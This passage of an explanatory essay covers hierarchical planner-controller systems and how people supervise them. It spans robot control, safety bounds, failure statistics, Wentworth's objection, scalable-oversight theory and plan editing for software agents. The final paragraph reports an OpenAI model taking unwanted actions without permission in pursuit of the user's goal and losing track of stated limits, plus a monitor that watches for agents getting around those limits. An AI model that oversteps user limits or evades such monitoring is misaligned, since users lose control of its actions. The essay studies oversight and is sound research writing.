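A second problem arises when the planner learns alongside the controller. The same instruction from the planner can produce different results as the controller improves, which researchers call *non-stationarity*. Suppose that early in training the planner sends the eraser to the top left corner, and the controller drops it because it hasn't yet learned to move it reliably. The planner's records then count that corner as a bad choice. Later the controller can reach the corner easily, but the planner is still learning from the old records.

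Singh and colleagues' remedy is to train a network that scores the planner's choices by progress on the whole task, independently of the controller's behaviour, and to use it to rescore the old records. They also add a term in training that steers the planner towards subgoals the current controller can achieve. The method succeeded more than half the time on difficult tasks such as pushing objects or picking them up, where most other methods made little progress.

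Designers can also finish the controller first and keep it fixed, so that the planner doesn't have to adapt to a changing controller. In *Yell At Your Robot*, for example, only the planner learned from spoken corrections. A fixed controller also helps the supervisor, who would otherwise have to relearn what it can do after each change. But the controller can still receive commands it can't carry out.

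*HITCH* addresses this problem by limiting commanded pelvis height to between 0.30 and 0.79 metres and by training the controller on postures that the planner uses but people rarely adopt. Given the same commands, this controller followed them more accurately than other controllers, and the robot completed more tasks with it.

Small errors can also make a reasonable plan infeasible partway through. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) reports that position errors, sensor delays and bumps can build up between planning steps until the robot can no longer follow the planned path stably.

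### A guaranteed limit on the error

A planner can allow for tracking error if the maximum error is known. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to calculate that maximum, and a longer paper of the same name (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) extended the method.

The method uses two mathematical models of one machine. The *planning model* is deliberately simple, and control engineers often call such a model a *reduced-order model*. For a quadrotor, it can be a point that moves in any direction up to a certain speed. The *tracking model* is more realistic, with ten variables for the quadrotor's position, speed and tilt, and it includes wind. Before the flight, a computer calculates how far apart the two models can get if the tracking model follows as well as possible while the planning model and the wind move in whatever way widens the gap most. The largest gap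 is called the *tracking error bound*.

In flight, the system repeats four steps:

1. It senses nearby obstacles.
2. It enlarges each obstacle by the tracking error bound.
3. The planner finds a route for the simple model around the enlarged obstacles.
4. The controller follows the route. It can use any ordinary method while the error is small, but near the bound it switches to the best response from the chase.

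If the quadrotor stays within the bound and the route stays clear of the enlarged obstacles, the quadrotor can't hit the real ones. This suits plan-level intervention because a supervisor could redraw the route without thinking about tilt or wind.

The guarantee makes the planner cautious. A robot 0.5 metres wide has 0.25 metres to spare on each side when it drives down the middle of a corridor 1.0 metre wide. If the bound is 0.3 metres, enlarging both walls by that much leaves a gap of 0.4 metres, which is narrower than the robot, so the planner rejects the corridor. Yet the robot might never stray more than 0.1 metres from its path, in which case it could have driven through safely. A supervisor who can see this has to accept the detour or give up the guarantee.

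Bounds can be much larger than the errors in practice. In one of Chen, Herbert and colleagues' simulations, the bound was at least 1.11 metres, but the quadrotor's error never reached 0.45 metres. If the corridor robot had the same ratio, its error would stay below about 0.12 metres. The calculation assumes that the planner makes the worst possible moves, but a real planner doesn't choose moves to maximize the error. Letting the bound start small and grow over time helped a little, cutting the flight time from 14.6 to 13.4 seconds.

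The larger obstacle for a humanoid is the computation. For a simulated car with five variables, the computer had to work through a grid of

31 × 31 × 45 × 27 × 47 ≈ 55 million points,

which took 23 hours. Chen, Herbert and colleagues say that five variables are about the limit. They managed the ten-variable quadrotor only because its equations split into separate pieces with at most four variables each. The whiteboard robot has 50 joint angles and 50 joint speeds. With 30 values for each, the grid would have 30¹⁰⁰ points, or about 10¹⁴⁸. The exponential growth that imitation escapes does apply here. The humanoid's equations don't split up neatly either, because moving an arm shifts the balance of the whole body.

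Other methods can handle more variables, though some give looser or approximate bounds. Designers can also simply choose a safety margin, which is common practice but guarantees nothing. Even a correctly computed bound assumes perfect sensing and an accurate tracking model, which would be hard to obtain for a hand pressing an eraser against a board.

### Making the best of an impossible command

Instead of preventing bad commands, designers can make the controller cope with them. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5*, built a controller for a humanoid with 29 joints that follows whole-body movements from a human operator or a planner. When a command is implausible, such as sitting down where there is no chair, the controller carries out as much of it as seems possible:

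1. Before each command arrives, a network predicts which commands would make sense, based on what the robot has just done and felt. The prediction consists of up to four clusters, such as walking at various speeds or jumping to various heights.
2. The software picks the cluster that the actual command most likely belongs to. It measures the command's distance M from the centre of the cluster, relative to how spread out the cluster is.
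3. If M is 3 or less, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the software moves it towards the centre until the distance is 3:

z* = μ + (3 / M) · (z − μ),

where z is the original command in the network's own coordinates, μ is the centre of the cluster and z* is what the robot tries to do. At M = 6, for example, half of the departure from the centre remains.

Cheng and colleagues tested the controller in simulation on 136 recorded movements that were physically implausible. It got through 83.1% of them without a fall or a dangerous collision, compared with 50.0 to 70.6% for three other controllers. It succeeded in 81.3% of trials on steps, boxes and other terrain, compared with at most 18.7% for the others. It also got up from 99.3% of falls, while the others got up from at most 5.9%.

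These results could have causes other than the filter in step 3. When Cheng and colleagues removed the filter, the predictions and the practice at getting up from falls all at once, survival on implausible commands dropped to 64.7%, so this comparison doesn't show how much the filter contributed. They also simulated a spinning kick, in which the robot's own body gets in the way. The robot attempted the kick and fell without the filter, but with the filter it made the turn and left out the kick.

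A controller can also survive a command without following it accurately. The tracked body parts were on average 15.8 cm from their commanded positions on the implausible movements and 7.7 cm away on ordinary ones. An error of 7.7 cm is small enough for walking across a room, but an eraser that far from the board would not clean it, so a planner would have to track the hand and keep correcting its position.

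Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter detects unfamiliar behaviour, not physical danger. If a supervisor needed an unusual posture to get the robot out of an unusual situation, the filter would weaken the command. Unless the software reported the change, the supervisor would see only that the robot had carried out part of the command. The filter would also let a dangerous command through unaltered if it resembled everyday movement.

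### A controller that ignored its plan

Sometimes a controller does the task well without following the plan at all. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model, into a planner and a controller. The planner issues waypoints, each with a target position for the arm, a gripper state and a number of steps. The controller receives each waypoint with the camera images and the written instruction.

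To find out whether the waypoints mattered, Xie and colleagues replaced each target with the arm's current position and kept everything else the same. The resulting change in the actions was 0.6% of the variation that the model's random noise causes between runs, compared with 281% when they swapped the main camera image. On long simulated tasks, the robot succeeded in 91.0% of trials with or without the targets. A supervisor could have moved a waypoint and seen no effect on the robot.

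This happens because the images and instruction in the training recordings were enough to work out the right movement, so the controller never needed the waypoint. When Xie and colleagues simply fed the waypoint into every layer of the network, the controller relied on it too heavily. It headed for the target while making little use of the camera images, and succeeded in only 15% of trials.

A gentler version adds random noise to the target in training and leaves it out 15% of the time, and it lets the extra connections affect only the rough shape of the movement. This raised success to 96.2%, and erasing the targets now lowered success by 7.4 percentage points. On a real robot with two arms, this version succeeded in 51 of 60 trials and the version without it in 46. That difference is too small to show that this version works better on the robot.

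Even after the fix, the robot succeeded in almost 89% of the simulated trials with its targets erased. Being able to work without targets is useful if the planner makes mistakes, but less so if a supervisor wants to send the robot somewhere else. Xie and colleagues erased targets rather than moving them to another object, so their tests don't show what the robot would do if a corrected waypoint contradicted the written instruction.

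The form of the plan also affects how well a controller follows it. *VLA-OS* (2025) tested controllers separately from planners by giving them correct plans and measuring how often they completed each step. The controllers followed plans tied to the camera image more easily, which is a reason to let supervisors mark an image as well as talk.

### Counting failures at each level

If nearly all failures came from the controller, correcting the planner would achieve little. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) defines a planning error as choosing the wrong subgoal or sequence despite having enough information, and an execution error as failing to turn a reasonable intention into successful movement.

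In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated how common each type of failure was for a robot in simulated kitchens. They examined 193 of 893 failed attempts by a vision-language-action model with no separate planner. In 24% of failures, the robot chose the wrong target, such as the wrong burner knob. In another 19%, it lost track of the task. For example, when asked to put two pieces of broccoli in a pot and stir, it began stirring while one piece was still on the counter. In 53%, it failed at physical execution, and in most of the rest it ran out of time.

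A supervisor who corrected only the plan could therefore hope to prevent about 43% of these failures. Kwon and colleagues found a higher figure, with more than 70% of failing instructions lacking the right target or plan, but they used different models and tasks.

Shen and colleagues then had GPT-6 Astra supervise the robot. By default, it checks the camera images every eight seconds of simulated time. If the robot has made no progress, it first rewords the instruction. After two physical failures at the same step, it can move the robot itself for a limited time and then hand back control. Success in 200 scenes rose from 57.5% to 70.5%. The table sorts the scenes by the strongest help the robot received:

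| Strongest help | Solved only with supervision | Solved only without it | Solved both ways | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 92 | 2 |
| New wording | 12 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Takeover | 15 | 9 | 5 | 36 |

Supervision probably contributed little to the ten successes in the first column that needed no help, because repeating the original instruction at intervals solved nine of those scenes. Rewording, a plan-level intervention, was the only help given in 31 scenes, and 19 of them succeeded. Of the 65 scenes with a takeover, 20 succeeded. This comparison doesn't show that rewording works better, because takeovers mostly came after other help had failed, so those scenes were harder. But nine of the 11 scenes that supervision spoiled involved a takeover. In a separate set of runs with a weaker supervising model, 22 of 35 failed attempts at a skill still missed their goal after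 the model intervened.

Supervision pays off only if it rescues more attempts than it ruins. Let b be the share of attempts that the robot completes alone, s the share of its failures that supervision rescues, and r the share of its successes that survive supervision. Shen and colleagues show that supervision at least breaks even when

r ≥ 1 − s · (1 − b) / b.

In the main test, b was 0.575 and s was 0.435, so r had to be at least 0.68, and it was 0.90. For a robot that already succeeds 95% of the time, the same rescue rate would require an r of about 0.98. The formula also applies to human supervisors, who need to interfere less as the robot gets better.

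*VoLo* (2026) uses a vision-language model to direct a robot through long tasks, and counts the model's own mistakes. Wrong plans were rare, at most nine in 90 episodes for any model tested. More than 67% of the mistakes were misjudgements of whether the controller had finished a step. A person could often correct such a mistake easily, for instance by telling the whiteboard robot that it has missed a patch.

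*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which tested several models on a low-cost arm, found frequent execution failures in all of them, including π0.5, which misunderstood the task least often. The researchers counted repeatedly making the same movement as an execution failure, but Shen and colleagues might have classed some of those cases as losing track of the task. The percentages depend on such choices, so comparing them between studies is risky.

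### The cup and the hot pan

A controller can also meet every target and still behave unacceptably. For example, a humanoid with 50 joints might be carrying a cup in its right hand and a hot frying pan in its left, with a child standing nearby. The planner sends three numbers, the cup's next position. Two controllers move the cup to exactly that point at the same moment without spilling, so both have zero tracking error. But one holds the pan close to the robot's body, while the other swings the left arm out for balance and brushes the pan past the child's face.

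A plan that specifies three coordinates leaves 47 of the 50 dimensions to the controller, just as a seven-joint arm can move its elbow while its hand stays still. Anyone who approves the three coordinates has therefore approved any movement that produces them.

Real controllers respond differently to the same command. Cheng and colleagues sent one operator's movements to two humanoids at once, each with a different controller. One robot sat down on a box, while the other stopped in a half-squat. When the operator made a lifting movement, one robot lifted a box and held it, while the other copied the gesture but dropped its box.

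A controller trained on human movement would probably learn some sensible habits, such as keeping its arms close to its body, but it can't avoid a child it has no information about. Cheng and colleagues chose not to give their controller a camera because they expect the planner above it to observe the scene and choose the movement. Their commands describe the whole body, so the planner could specify where the pan goes. With a three-number command, the planner might detect the child but couldn't specify where the pan goes, leaving that to a controller that can't detect the child.

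Some planners send even less information to the controller. *Distilling a Hierarchical Policy for Planning and Control* (Ha, Park and colleagues, 2020) used a one-number command to steer a simulated humanoid whose actions each had 36 numbers. After learning from a few imitation tasks, the system could also steer the humanoid through a cluttered area. One number can be enough to choose a direction, but it can't also specify what the hands should do.

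Designers could add the pan's position to the planner's output, which would then have six numbers. That would solve this case, but only because someone had thought to include the pan.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, raises a general form of this problem in the comments on his post *alignment as translation*. The post argues that the central difficulty in getting AI to do what people want is translating human concepts into whatever low-level terms the AI works with. One commenter suggested an arrangement much like the planner and controller, in which a slow upper level would do the creative, unpredictable thinking and a fast lower level would carry out its instructions. People would check the messages between the two, which would be infrequent and in readable language. The commenter pointed out that large businesses and armies already work this way.

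Wentworth replied that checking these messages doesn't make the problem any easier, because "the low-level AI's behavior still has to be understood by a human". The commenter answered that if the lower level is known to follow its rules, nobody needs to keep checking it. Wentworth's concern was that a system can follow its rules perfectly, as the controller that swings the pan does, and still do something people didn't expect. He noted that the Python interpreter never departs from the rules of the language, yet programs constantly surprise people.

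Wentworth had in mind systems much more powerful than robot controllers, including ones whose first serious mistake nobody would survive. The stakes are lower with a humanoid, because its manufacturer can recall it after one accident. The objection still applies, because the supervisor of a humanoid also needs to know what the controller will do with an approved plan.

The most natural reply is to test the controller. Another commenter proposed starting with simple tasks that people can check quickly, then removing the checks as trust grows. This approach suits robot controllers because many tasks use the same controller, and designers can run it thousands of times in simulation. Shen and colleagues tested each of their policies alone on 65 basic tasks, with 15 attempts at each. But when they later divided a set of unfamiliar tasks into 261 distinct steps, only 16 matched a skill they had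 measured.

Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. If a controller succeeds in all 15 attempts at a skill, its true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would take about 30,000 attempts without a failure to show that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts. Wentworth expects most of the risk to lie in such rare cases, so fixing 95% of problems might remove only a small part of it. The commenter hoped people could keep fixing what remained, with help from the improved systems, but Wentworth doubted that this would ever deal with the rarest cases.

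Designers can forbid certain results without predicting everything the controller might do. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) does this in a simulated electricity grid. A neural network proposes an action, such as disconnecting a line, and a separate program, the *shield*, simulates the result. If any line would carry more than its limit, the shield searches a short list of corrective actions and picks a safe one that differs as little as possible from the proposal. It does this however badly the network has been trained.

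Under normal conditions, an unshielded policy kept the grid running for an average of 164 of 200 steps, and a shielded one for 188. When a line was forced out of service, the unshielded policy lasted fewer than 50 steps on average, while the hierarchical version with a shield consistently lasted the whole run. But the shield checks only the short-term effects of each action, so a series of individually safe actions can still lead to grid failure. Random actions that had passed its check kept the grid running for only 102 steps.

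A shield is also harder to build for a kitchen than for a power grid. Each power line has a numerical limit, and engineers have good simulators of the grid. A rule such as "keep hot objects half a metre away from people" requires software that recognises the pan, the heat and the child, and predicts where the arm will go. Somebody has to think of the rule, too. The first commenter mentioned trading systems that shut down automatically when a market moves too far. Wentworth replied that people knew to watch for this only because they had foreseen the problem or already suffered from it. With Bahety and colleagues' method, a supervisor could add a rule about the pan after a near miss, because the rule concerns positions, but the software would still have to identify which objects are hot.

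People can also switch to action-level control when the controller misbehaves. This is reasonable for slow failures, such as a poor grip that the robot keeps repeating. It helps less with the pan, which may pass the child in under a second, because the operator in *ROVE* has to match the robot's pose before taking over. Even stopping the robot isn't always safe, as Cheng and colleagues point out for a humanoid moving over difficult terrain. To know when to take over, the supervisor also has to watch the whole body, including the 47 dimensions that planning was supposed to let them ignore.

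A supervisor who knows that the controller swings its free arm can prevent the accident by telling the robot to put the pan down before it picks up the cup. This corrects the plan without adjusting the joints directly, and it depends on the understanding of the controller that Wentworth says people need.

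## The same idea for long texts and software agents

A language model that writes an essay has far fewer controls than a humanoid. It chooses one word or part of a word at a time, and anyone who dislikes a word can replace it. But a 2,000-word essay takes at least 2,000 such choices, and its quality depends on how they fit together. A program that operates a computer also makes one click or key press at a time, and may need hundreds for a single request. For the whiteboard robot, a planner reduced the supervisor's effort partly by using fewer variables and partly by deciding less often, but for texts and software, nearly all of the reduction has to come from deciding less often.

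### Judging an essay in pieces

In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Yan and Lipton (2024) work out what a system can learn from people who can reliably judge only short stretches of its output. The planner makes Hh choices, and the controller takes Hl steps to carry out each one, so the output has Hh × Hl steps. People can judge at most max(Hh, Hl) steps at a time.

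An essay of 20 arguments with 100 words each has 2,000 words. A person judges either the outline, which has 20 entries, or one argument at a time, so no judgement covers more than 100 steps (words or outline entries). In general, people who can judge L steps at a time can supervise an output of up to L² steps this way, so a limit of 100 steps is enough for 10,000 words.

The planner's choice is an instruction such as "add an argument about cost", and the goal is the essay so far with that argument included. The controller writes up to 100 words and earns between zero and one point for each, for qualities such as clear structure. It also earns a bonus κ if the passage ends at the goal, with

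κ ≥ 2 × Hh × Hl.

In this essay the bonus κ for reaching a goal is at least 4,000 points, while all 2,000 words together can earn only 2,000. A clumsy passage that earns 30 points for its words and includes the argument therefore scores at least 4,030, and beats a stylish one that earns 90 but leaves the argument out. The bonus has to be this large because missing a goal can spoil everything that follows, for example if the next argument builds on the missing one. With this bonus, the planner can also learn as if each instruction will produce the intended result, which deals with the non-stationarity that Singh and colleagues describe.

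The main theorem is about *regret*, the total number of points the system loses during training compared with the best planner and controller for the same goals. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

total regret ≤ sum over subtasks of (regret on the subtask + Hh · Hl · √n),

where n is how often the system has attempted the subtask. Losses therefore add up over subtasks and do not multiply. If each of the 20 arguments earned two points less than it could have, and the controller reached every goal, the essay would lose 40 points. With a standard learning algorithm, the average loss per essay halves when the number of practice essays quadruples.

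However, the sum can have very many terms. In a maze with identical rooms, what the system learns in one room applies to the others. But in an essay, making the argument about cost is a separate subtask after each different opening, unless those subtasks are known to be equivalent. Since an essay can open in an enormous number of ways, the theorem gives only a weak guarantee for real writing.

### Scores and comparisons

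People can give feedback by scoring outputs or by comparing two of them. With scores, the system needs feedback only on the 100-word passages. If the supervisor gives a passage about cost 70 points and a passage about history 50, the planner can use those scores to choose between the two arguments, so nobody has to read an outline.

Comparisons of passages are less informative, because a supervisor who prefers one passage about cost to another has ranked two ways of making the same argument but hasn't said whether cost is a better argument than history. Yan and Lipton prove that for any deterministic learning method there is a problem on which regret never falls below a fixed amount, however many such comparisons people make. Supervisors may therefore have to compare outlines too. In some problems, though, comparisons of passages already contain the information needed to rank outlines, so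 comparing outlines as well only slows learning.

It is not obvious how to compare outlines before the essays are written. One way is to imagine each argument as the system would write it now. Another is to imagine each argument written perfectly, which is easier but can favour an ambitious outline that the system would carry out badly. Halving the part of the error that depends on comparing passages takes four times as many of those comparisons with the first method and 16 times as many with the second. But the first method requires people to know how well the controller currently performs, much as Wentworth argued they must.

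The essay example assumes that every goal is reachable, so each argument must fit into 100 words. It also assumes that the goals are well chosen, because the system learns to do as well as those goals allow and no better. Yan and Lipton show that the system can learn to pick the best of several sets of goals, but someone still has to supply those sets.

The theory also assumes that people judge short passages reliably. A person who reads only the 17th argument, which comes 1,600 words into the essay, can't see that it contradicts the third. The work is purely theoretical and includes no human trial, so it doesn't show how often people would miss such contradictions.

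### Summarising a novel from the bottom up

OpenAI had already tried judging a long task in pieces. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels:

1. Software cuts the book into passages short enough for the model to read.
2. The model summarises each passage, using its summaries of earlier passages as context.
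3. Software joins neighbouring summaries, typically ten to 13 at a time, and the model summarises the result.
4. Step 3 repeats until one summary is left.

Each summary is between a fifth and a tenth as long as the text it summarises. At one eighth of the length each time, a 100,000-word novel would shrink to 12,500 words, then to about 1,560, then to about 195. The model learned first from summaries that people wrote and then from people's choices between pairs of its own summaries. People judged each summary only against the text it summarised, which was either a passage of the book or a set of earlier summaries. Having someone read the whole book for each judgement would have cost over 50 times as much.

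The test used 40 popular books from 2020, none of which the model had seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, and more than 15% scored five. But on average its summaries scored well below the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single stage, because errors accumulated from one stage to the next. The theorem about losses adding up doesn't apply here, since the training did not reward an earlier summary for being useful to the one built from it. The software divided the books mechanically, so the experiment tests whether people can judge a long task in pieces, but not whether a planner can choose good goals.

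Anyone who read only one piece of the text could not see some of the errors. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the model summarised this as a proposal of marriage. The rest of the chapter makes clear that it was an invitation to dance. Wu and colleagues expect similar trouble with a clue in a mystery that seems unimportant until later, or with resentment that builds through many small details. However, a person who doubts a statement in the final summary can trace it through the earlier summaries to the original passage.

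Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need to summarize it in pieces. But the person checking the summary still has to read the novel or rely on pieces of it.

### Plans for agents that use computers

*Towards General Computer Control with Hierarchical Agents and Multi-Level Action Spaces* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small agent that controls a computer at two levels. The upper level chooses whether to use a single key, a key combination, a mouse action or a command such as "wait" or "stop". The lower level then picks one of 92 keys, 78 combinations, 648 mouse actions or four commands. Specifying one of these 822 actions takes just under 10 bits, or about a second at Zheng and Meister's rate.

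The agent succeeded on 92.1% of tasks with fewer than eight steps. For longer tasks, the paper gives 58.8% in one place and 72.2% in another, and its overall average of 80.8% fits the lower figure. Nobody tried correcting the agent through its upper level. Doing so would not save a supervisor much work, because the upper level chooses again at every step and a choice such as "mouse" doesn't show what the agent is trying to do.

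A plan in words is more useful to a supervisor. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes a programming agent that writes a plan listing its goal, the files it will change, the steps, the risks and how it will check the result. The user approves the plan or sends it back. One developer in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) finds code much less tiring to review after specifying exactly how to build it.

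*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system that Microsoft researchers built for browsing the web, running code and handling files. The user can edit each step of the plan before accepting it, and can take over the browser at any time. The system asks the user for permission before actions that it can't undo. Plans are short, with a median of two steps on three of the four sets of test tasks.

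To measure the benefit of human help, the researchers had a language model play the user on 162 research questions. They gave the model a human-written solution to each question and told it not to reveal the answer. Success rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the system asked for help while working on only 10% of the questions. But on 18% of the questions, the system had no final answer and the simulated user supplied one, so better plans may explain only part of the gain. A real user might also not know how to solve the questions.

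### When people edit the plan

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested plan editing on 248 people, who used an agent built on GPT-3.5 for six simulated errands. Some could edit the plan, some could check and change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. The table gives the share of errands that ended correctly:

| Errand | Neither | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
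|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Exchanging currency (faulty plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting an alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

The differences in the top row could be due to chance. In the currency errand, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. Editing the plan helped a little. The alarm plan was already correct, and people who edited it often made it worse. The trip plan was also correct, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request, so checking its actions helped and editing the plan did not.

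Premise 5 requires people to recognise a bad plan, and they had trouble with this too. The currency plan always failed when nobody edited it, yet only 11% and 20% of people in the two groups that couldn't edit it distrusted it. In the view of He and colleagues, plausible plans mislead people. Editing plans also increased mental demand and frustration. Newer models write better plans than GPT-3.5, so people have less to fix, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

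Prompting people to think harder about a plan has not clearly solved this. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people plans and drafts for five writing tasks and put a mistake into three of the plans. People who had to identify the plan's assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who had to imagine changing a step, but not significantly less often than people with no prompt. Their feedback was also less accurate than that of people with no prompt, after adjusting for differences between people and tasks.

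### Mistakes inside an approved step

A person can approve a sensible plan and still get a wrong answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 people using Magentic-UI to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the answers were wrong, most often because the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three of those users noticed. A plan to look up both prices and subtract one from the other would be correct and still allow this mistake.

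In a second study, 12 people used three kinds of summary to judge finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's process and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect differences in task difficulty. But people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. In a third study, an improved display based on the list helped people find errors faster but not more accurately, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

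Checking partway through limits how much work a mistake can spoil. If an agent goes wrong at step 5 of 30, a user who checks only at the end finds 25 more steps built on the mistake, while one who checks at step 10 finds five. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to choose the checkpoints. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with intermediate checks than with a check only at the end, and 39 of the participants preferred the intermediate checks.

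In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of the software practitioners surveyed reviewed an agent's changes step by step, and several interviewees skipped its written reasoning because there was too much of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core weakness. Users who see many permission requests start to approve them without looking. The document lists reviewing plans before execution as one alternative.

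People can also miss actions while they are reading the plan. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for instance into accepting terms they had not read. Supervision helped them avoid the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected. But eight participants described switching between the written plan and the live screen, and they often missed actions when the screen changed quickly.

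An instruction can also leave open how the agent may carry it out. OpenAI had to reduce one model's tendency to take unwanted actions without permission in pursuit of the user's goal. Even when the user states a limit, the agent may lose track of it. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and trained the model to do better. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole run for signs that the agent is getting around the user's limits. If the monitor detects a problem, it can pause the session and alert the user, who then doesn't have to read the whole run.
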